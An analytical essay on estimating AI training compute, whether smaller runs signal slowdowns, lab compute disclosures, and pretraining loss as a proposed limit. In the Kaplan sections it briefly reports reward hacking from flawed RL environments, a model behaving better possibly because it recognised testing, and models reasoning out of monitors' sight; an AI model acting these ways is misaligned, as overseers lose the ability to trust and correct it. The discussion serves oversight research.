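| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | 2.0 |
| Cost, from multiplying all three | about $130 million | about $1.2 billion | 9.2 |

The ninefold range overstates the uncertainty. The $130 million figure combines the low ends for cluster size, duration and price. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fall at or below their 10th percentiles is one in a thousand. Usually a low value for one input goes with a middle or high value for another, so the errors partly cancel.

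How much they cancel depends on the shape of each distribution. A common choice is to treat each input as uncertain by a multiplying factor, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The widths of the three ranges then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√((ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.83)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 1.30, and e^1.30 ≈ 3.7

On that basis, the 80% interval for the run's cost is about $205 million to $750 million, a factor of 3.7, with a central estimate near $390 million. There is a little over a 1% chance that the run cost less than $130 million, and about the same chance that it cost more than $1.2 billion. The inputs may not be independent. A larger cluster finishes the same work sooner, which would narrow the interval further, while errors that push two inputs in the same direction would widen it. The central estimate is about an eighth of the $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly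 spent on training compute in 2024.

Estimating FLOP doesn't require a price. The ranges for chip count and run length give between 86 million and 396 million H100-hours, with a central estimate of about 185 million. At the H100's 16-bit speed and 35% utilisation, that central estimate comes to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end, which assumes the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30% utilisation, is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

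Epoch AI's list of large models has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is lower than all of these. That figure would match the centre of the range only if the chips ran at about 10% of their rated speed. More likely, the figures differ because they come from different methods. The list marks the entry low-precision and groups it with models whose compute Epoch AI imputed from test scores, a method that gives a low figure to a very large model that scores only modestly better than smaller ones. The largest model in Epoch AI's accuracy test was also only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so nobody had checked the method on models as large as GPT-4.5.

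One research group's public data support two estimates of the size of the same OpenAI training run, and they differ by a factor of 3.6. OpenAI has not published its own figure, so neither estimate is settled. A reader who mixes figures from the two sources could reach very different conclusions about OpenAI's trend.

### What later disclosures showed

The clearest case of a lab correcting an outside estimate is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, had described it as a 10^26 FLOP-class model, and Anthropic contacted him. According to the resulting note, which Willison (2025) quoted on 2 March, Sonnet 3.7 "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger.

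The two halves of that correction are consistent, because at the prices and utilisation rates used above, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $85 million to $280 million, more than a few tens of millions. Epoch AI later used Anthropic's remark to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10^25, so the original claim was probably about three times too high.

In December 2026 Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. He said that most of the year's models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and "in many cases they used considerably less". That limit includes RL training, so an outside estimate that exceeds it for pretraining alone is further off than it looks. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, made the same disclosure that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic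 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, he acknowledged that it put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. He also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

If he is right about efficiency, outsiders overestimate compute because they fill gaps with typical industry values, which are too high for a lab that needs less compute than its peers.

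In backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, explained how he had arrived at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series. He assumed roughly 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, and applied the six-operations formula. After Anthropic's disclosure, he revised his assumptions to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. This gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of his earlier estimate. The drop is that large because the number of training tokens rises with the size of the model, so compute depends on the square of the parameter count.

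His revised hardware guess is consistent with this. He now supposes the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at around 40% utilisation, which would need about 85 days to do 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This agreement is weak confirmation, because he changed several inputs at once to fit a single published limit and his beliefs about Anthropic's profit margins. The limit is an upper bound, so the true figure could be lower still.

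Nesov also cut his guess for the run that Anthropic has delayed to January, from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The old figure was in 8-bit operations and the new one is in 16-bit. He notes that Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, so on those chips the two runs would take almost the same time, at almost the same hardware cost, despite the fourfold difference in FLOP.

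Some estimates have held up. Epoch AI imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its test scores, which converts to a cost of $30 million to $100 million, with a central estimate of about $58 million. This is consistent with Dario Amodei's statement that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 can be checked only loosely. The start-up Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate is correct. But Epoch AI thought Inflection-2.5 had needed at least 10^25 FLOP, like its weaker predecessor, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more. If so, and if Inflection knew how much compute GPT-4 had used, the GPT-4 estimate was a little low.

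Clear underestimates are harder to find. Imputation gave the smallest Llama-3 model half its true compute, and the listed figure for GPT-4.5 may well be too low. Part of the reason may be that labs choose which errors to correct. A company has an obvious motive to object when an estimate puts its model above a regulatory threshold, and less of one when the estimate is too low. But McCandlish said that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which would cover more of its own models.

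Estimates that err consistently in one direction also distort forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolated the trends of the time and projected a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. If leading labs can advance the frontier with less compute than that threshold, as Anthropic says it has, the count could fall short even if no one has slowed down.

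### How large a change has to be

A comparison of two models is subject to the errors in both estimates. If the errors are independent, they combine in the same way as the GPT-4.5 inputs did, so two estimates that are each accurate to within a factor of 3 give a ratio that is accurate only to within a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7. An apparent change smaller than that is compatible with no change. The table applies the same calculation to Epoch AI's other grades and to imputation, which it treats as accurate to within a factor of 5. Its last column assumes that half the variance in each estimate, on a logarithmic scale, comes from errors that the two models share.

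| Quality of both estimates | Range of each | Change needed, independent errors | Change needed, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ×3 | ×4.7 | ×3 |
| Imputed from test scores | ×5 | ×10 | ×5 |
| Likely | ×10 | ×26 | ×10 |
| Speculative | ×31 | ×130 | ×31 |

Errors shared by two estimates matter less when the estimates are compared, because they cancel in the ratio. If an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for two Claude models and Anthropic actually gets 30% on both, each estimate is a third too high but the ratio between them is correct. A discount on rented chips or a general efficiency advantage also cancels if it was equally large for both models. Outsiders could therefore have overestimated every Claude model fourfold and still have judged the growth from one to the next correctly. Errors can't be expected to cancel in a comparison between a Claude model and a GPT model, because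 the two labs differ in their methods, prices and chips.

The errors don't cancel if the lab changes something between the two models, such as its chips or number format, or if it adopts a better training method or starts counting RL compute in the total. Nesov thinks Anthropic found methods in 2026 that make its pretraining about three times as effective per operation. An analyst who didn't know about them would overestimate the newer models' compute by more than the older models' and report growth where there was little.

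The figures in Epoch AI's list imply that OpenAI's training compute grew threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which is within the error even for two estimates graded "confident", the best grade. Estimating from hardware gives an elevenfold increase, which would exceed that error, but neither of these estimates is graded confident. Since a short pause doesn't change a run's total compute, estimates of run size could reveal only something much larger, such as a lab's runs staying the same size for a couple of generations while its rivals' grew tenfold. Even then, the lab might have other reasons. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more of its effort into RL on a smaller model.

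## Why a smaller training run need not mean a slowdown

Until August 2025, OpenAI had trained every GPT model with more compute than the one before it. GPT-5 broke the pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, this seemed to confirm headlines from the previous autumn that scaling, the practice of training each model with far more compute than the last, was dead. Anyone who reasons from a smaller run to a slower lab relies on four premises:

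- The run really was smaller than the one before it.
- The released model came from the largest run that the lab carried out in that period.
- The final run takes most of the compute that the lab puts into better models, so a smaller run means less research.
- A model trained with less compute improves less.

Estimation error can make an unchanged run look smaller, as the conflicting figures for GPT-4.5 show. Even if the figures were exact, a smaller run would not establish a slowdown, because labs use most of their research compute for other work and have found ways to improve models that take less compute.

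### Where research compute goes

The best-known breakdown of a lab's compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors that September, so the last quarter's figures are projections. The reported figures include $1.8 billion for inference, $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research compute was amortised over "multiple years", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, bringing the total for training and research to $5 billion.

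It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. The estimate was about $500 million, or 9.6% of research compute, and most of that was for GPT-4.5. The rest of the $5 billion went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

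The 9.6% depends on several guesses, but none of them changes the conclusion. If OpenAI spread its research compute over one year, the total would fall to $4 billion and the share would rise to 12%. Over four years, the share would be about 7%. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $750 million, the top of the earlier 80% range, final runs would be less than a fifth of the total.

Disclosures by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since made a check possible. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents disclosed their spending on research compute. Both also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the compute used in the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, converted each model's training FLOP into dollars at rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Like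 Epoch AI, they matched spending to models released about a quarter later.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. Much of it comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since its research figure covers only fees to outside cloud companies and omits hardware that it owns. The cost of RL is also uncertain. In the main text of their article, Denain and Wu assume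 that chips reach 5 to 20% of their rated speed during RL, but in the appendix they assume 1 to 10%.

All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs take a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. If chips ran at 35% of their rated speed in final runs and half that in experiments, a final run with 10% of the spending would still account for only 18% of the FLOP.

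If a lab like OpenAI halved its final runs and changed nothing else, its research compute would fall by about 5%. Other changes can easily offset a drop of that size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $9 billion for 2025, up from $5 billion, using projections reported by The Information. Epoch AI therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are counted.

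Experiments also help a lab find better methods, which reduce the compute that later runs need. Tadepalli uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If a lab cancels a final run that would have taken 10% of its research compute and gives the chips to experiments, the experiments get 11% more compute. By this formula, software progress speeds up by about 5%. The exponents are rough, but it is clear enough that a lab can find improvements faster for a while by training less.

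### GPT-5

Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 (2.3 × 10^26) but only about a fifth below the GPT-4.5 figure in Epoch AI's own list (6.4 × 10^25). Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, though it says the exact numbers are uncertain.

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all the training that comes after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers developed new techniques for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, at about a hundredth of the cost.

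Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies with the benchmark.

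This explains why OpenAI could use a smaller base model (the model that comes out of pretraining), but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a base the size of GPT-4.5 and get a better model still. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time and of compute for experiments. The techniques needed a lot of testing and a large supply of good training tasks, and each test takes more compute on a bigger model. Time was short because Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then taught a smaller one to imitate it.

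OpenAI also had too few chips to spare for a much larger run. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the earlier pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have had to commit about half of them to one run for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible". The company needed the same chips for customers and experiments. All of these reasons come from outsiders, and OpenAI has published nothing that confirms them.

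Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that much of the press, including New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times, was wrong to take GPT-5's modest lead over its rivals as a sign that progress was slowing. Reviewers had compared GPT-4 with much older models, but GPT-5 with models only months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

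Obsolete also cites estimates from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of the longest programming tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. This time horizon was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Obsolete describes this as a slight slowdown, since the first jump was 33-fold and the second 27-fold. But the first jump took 34 months and the second only 29. The time horizon doubled about every 6.7 months in the earlier period and every 6.1 months in the later one, so on this measure OpenAI's progress was slightly faster in the period that ended with a smaller training run.

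Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would reverse the drop and probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, labs could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training after that would take nearly as much compute as tripling both. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good pretraining data or RL environments could limit the runs.

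OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 but has not said how much compute they took, so outsiders can't check the forecast directly. The best indirect evidence is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes from this record that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, that pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, and that the leap to GPT-6.2 was huge. Larger runs could explain this pattern, but so could better data and methods. A run of 10^27 FLOP may still be ahead, since Josh You expected none before 2027.

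### The "wall" reports of late 2024

The headlines that GPT-5 seemed to confirm came from reports about all three leading labs of the time. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* summarized them that December. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was behind schedule. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on its predecessors, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

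The absence of Claude 3.5 Opus looked like the clearest sign of trouble. Anthropic had promised it for 2024, along with a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku arrived in October with an improved version of the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Opus did not. Anthropic also removed the words "later this year" from its page about its models.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, gave a rival account. Its sources said that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model performed well. Instead of selling it, the company had used it to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers during RL. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model if it could move most of that model's ability into a cheaper one.

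Understanding AI argued that both accounts could be true. It reasoned that a lab with a dramatically better large model would sell it at a high price. OpenAI had just announced a $200-a-month subscription, which suggested that it expected customers to pay for a strong enough model. Keeping the large models back therefore suggested that they were good enough to teach smaller ones but not good enough to sell.

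Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and the reason remains unclear. In January 2025, Dario Amodei contradicted part of the SemiAnalysis account, writing that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But he dated that training to early 2024, so his denial may not cover the improved version released in October 2024. Both sides agreed that Anthropic trained the larger model, which matters more than their dispute for estimating the size of runs. Anyone who judged the company's 2024 runs by its released models would have missed the biggest one.

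OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which allowed a better test of the reports. Kaplan has compared models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. The larger run raised the score by 10 points over GPT-4o. OpenAI gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o by applying RL to get o1, whose pretraining loss is about the same as GPT-4o's. Claude Sonnet similarly rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss.

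The reporters were therefore right that bigger pretraining runs were giving poor returns compared with the alternatives, but readers who concluded that AI progress was stalling were wrong. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. This was about half a year before the reports and roughly when labs began to rely more on RL. The scores from before 2023 are uncertain, so the earlier pace is less reliable than the later one, but an error there would have to be very large to turn the acceleration into a stall.

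The largest runs have not reliably produced the best models. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Despite its record size, xAI's Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried "to brute force their way to a result".

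### One week in July

If run size is a poor guide, a lab could instead publish how it divides its compute. Anthropic began to do this on 17 September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It included compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

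The allocation figure covers a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, according to the news site Infobae. That week, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluations. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work.

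The 6% is best read as a minimum for that week, because the other 94% includes some work that helps safety. It is also a share of compute, not of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Labs have no standard way of sorting this work, so 6% at a rival lab could mean something different.

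A single week may also be unrepresentative, because final runs are concentrated in time. Suppose they take 10% of a lab's research compute over a year, all in one run of 100 days. The run then occupies about 36% of research compute while it lasts. If everything else shrinks in proportion, safety work that takes 6% in an ordinary week takes under 4% during the run. The lab could publish either number without changing any policy.

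Repeated snapshots would help, and Anthropic says it will publish them regularly. But safety's share of compute can rise without a slowdown. If safety gets 6 of every 100 units of research compute, its share reaches 12% when the lab doubles safety work within the same total or cuts everything else from 94 units to 44. Only the second is a slowdown, so readers need the total as well as the percentage to tell them apart. A breakdown of the remaining 94% into pretraining, RL and experiments would also help.

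The July week can still serve as a baseline because it fell shortly before Anthropic's pause in higher-risk RL environments. With a matching figure for mid-August, including totals, outsiders could measure for the first time how much a pause changes a lab's use of compute.

### When a smaller run is evidence

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a disclosure that could reveal a real slowdown. About every two weeks, labs would report how their chip-hours were divided among customers, safeguards, capabilities research, other research and idle chips, and an outside auditor would check the report. In the paper's invented example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a lab's compute in normal times to 20% when the lab is deliberately slowing down, while the share for customers rises to 51%.

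A smaller final run alongside a shift like that would be good evidence of a slowdown. Without such a disclosure, an analyst can look for three other things.

One sign of a slowdown would be a lab's research compute as a whole shrinking, or growing much more slowly than its total compute. Its financial accounts show this only roughly and after a delay. Anthropic's spending on all compute has grown about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That makes it hard to interpret the modest size of most Claude models in 2026 as a cutback. METR also estimates that Anthropic's research has sped up over the past year, and Tadepalli attributes more than half of the speed-up to causes other than help from AI, mainly growth in research compute.

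A lab may also have a larger model that it hasn't released. Outsiders often learn of such models late or not at all, and even a released model reflects compute decisions from months earlier. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 in September 2024 and released it five months later, so its size was based on decisions the company made in spring 2024.

The third is whether the lab's models have stopped improving, which takes time to judge because the scores are noisy. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is nearly 7 points wide, or about five and a half months of progress at the recent pace, so a shorter stall could easily go unnoticed.

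How strongly a smaller run suggests a slowdown also depends on when it happens. OpenAI could make up for GPT-5's smaller run because post-training was still so small that multiplying it was cheap. If post-training compute has since caught up with pretraining, as Epoch AI expected, a lab would need better methods to make up for a much smaller pretraining run, because a few million dollars of RL would no longer be enough. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that at least some labs have such methods, but a GPT-7 trained with much less compute than GPT-6 would still be stronger evidence of a slowdown than GPT-5 was.

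## Published training loss as a second measure

Pretraining loss indicates the quality of a pretrained model more directly than run size does. Labs normally keep it secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan replied on 4 December with the same record for Anthropic. Analysts can use the two records to check whether pretraining at these labs stalled when outsiders believed it had.

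### What log-perplexity measures

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure its loss, researchers take text that the model did not see in training and look up the probability it gave to each token that really did come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the remaining steps, which are to take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. For a test text of N tokens:

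log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

Ordinary perplexity is e raised to the training loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

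With the natural logarithm, GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91 converts to a perplexity of 2.48, and the 0.76 of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra converts to 2.14. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token therefore rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for Astra. Information theorists often use base 2, but using it here would incorrectly give GPT-4 a perplexity of 1.9.

### OpenAI's record

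OpenAI measures loss on a "fixed, held-out snapshot of company code", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its own pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general abilities.

The table combines Kaplan's figures with data from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his reply. The article gives more precise values and the scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

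| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | – |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's record, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The first line averages over a long flat stretch. Much of the early drop came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three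 years earlier.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to research and compute investments that took years to produce results, and partly to automation. It also says that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that later steps, such as RL, draw them out. He matches particular losses to particular abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. thezvi accepts the history but doubts that it shows causation, because loss and mathematical ability would both have improved over time even if they were only weakly linked.

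He worries that AI could soon do much of the research on pretraining methods. He thinks a burst of discoveries like the recent one in mathematics could come as early as 2027, and that work on monitoring and alignment would probably not keep up. He therefore proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

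For a lab that had reached a limit, this would work like a hold on its next run. Pachocki did not give a value for the first limit. At the pace since February, loss would fall from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier pace, reaching those values would take about 17 and 28 months.

He also lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure. Labs use different test data and train on different mixtures, which makes their values hard to compare. A given loss does not correspond to any task people care about. The measure misses progress outside pretraining, especially the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows how low loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable.

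The unknown floor matters most to anyone looking for a slowdown, because the same drop in loss can be a small or large share of what can still be removed. OpenAI's latest improvement was 0.029, from 0.761 to 0.732. That would be 18% of the removable loss if the floor were 0.60, and nearly half if it were 0.70. As a lab gets close to the floor, its curve flattens even if its models are improving as fast as before. Pachocki expects smaller gains in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence at that stage.

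### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but thinks it would be a poor basis for a limit. His first objection is that loss does not reflect RL at all. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scores lower on the index (137 against 149). A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A model with lower loss can also score worse than one released or tested around the same time. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and scored 177.4.

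Pachocki's view partly answers the GPT-4.5 example. OpenAI had not given GPT-4.5 the RL that made o3 strong, and he takes its lower loss to show what it could have become with that training. A limit meant to catch abilities before they appear might reasonably stop such a model first. But o3 was more capable in use, and a limit on loss alone would have missed it. Pachocki wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less on this point than Kaplan's example suggests.

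Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily game the measure. Under a limit, a lab would want its loss to look worse than it is. According to 机器之心, he gives several ways to do this without harming the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) shrinks at the end of pretraining, or testing on data in a format the model seldom saw. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so a lab would lose almost nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, a lab would have to release a worse product or lie.

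The third objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, labs could take a smaller base model and apply much heavier RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), which summarizes the exchange, notes that labs could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan thinks heavy RL is the riskier route. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a scoring flaw in even one can teach a model to chase scores.

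As evidence, Kaplan published results from automated alignment audits of four Claude models that went through the same post-training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with larger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

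He concedes that stronger pretraining has its own risk, because it lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read. He would track loss as an early warning alongside capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does.

### Comparing one lab with another

Anthropic's first model, Claude 1, had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, less than half that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude 1 was a far weaker model, so the two losses are not on the same scale. Two labs' values are comparable only if both labs use the same test text and split it into tokens the same way.

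Microsoft has met both conditions. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The result was 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, in a statement quoted by thezvi. At OpenAI's pace since February, the gap between 0.819 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is about four and a half months of progress. The comparison may be a little unfair to Microsoft, since OpenAI's models have probably learned from more code in the style of OpenAI's own.

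Few labs will let competitors test models on their private code, and Suleyman called Microsoft's access a special case. He suggested that labs might need to report bits per byte instead, which removes the effect of the tokenizer:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

One tokenizer might split a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens and another into 270. A model using the first tokenizer with a loss of 0.91 nats per token has a total loss of 273 nats. A model that predicts the file equally well using the second tokenizer has the same total loss, but its loss per token is 1.01, so it looks worse. Both models score 0.39 bits per byte. The labs would still need to agree on the test text, because bits per byte does not correct for some files being easier to predict.

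The same problem can arise within a single lab. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the published record may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the step from 0.91 to 0.904 could understate the improvement.

### Is the sharp turn in 2026 real?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but says it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it held out little data. With a small sample of one company's code, newer models might do well partly because their training data contained more code like it.

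Anthropic's losses offer a check because they come from another lab with its own measurements. According to the values 机器之心 lists, Claude's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. That is 2.4 times as fast, a clear acceleration but much smaller than OpenAI's. The acceleration is smaller still if the comparison includes only released models, the last of which is Fable 5.2 at 0.237.

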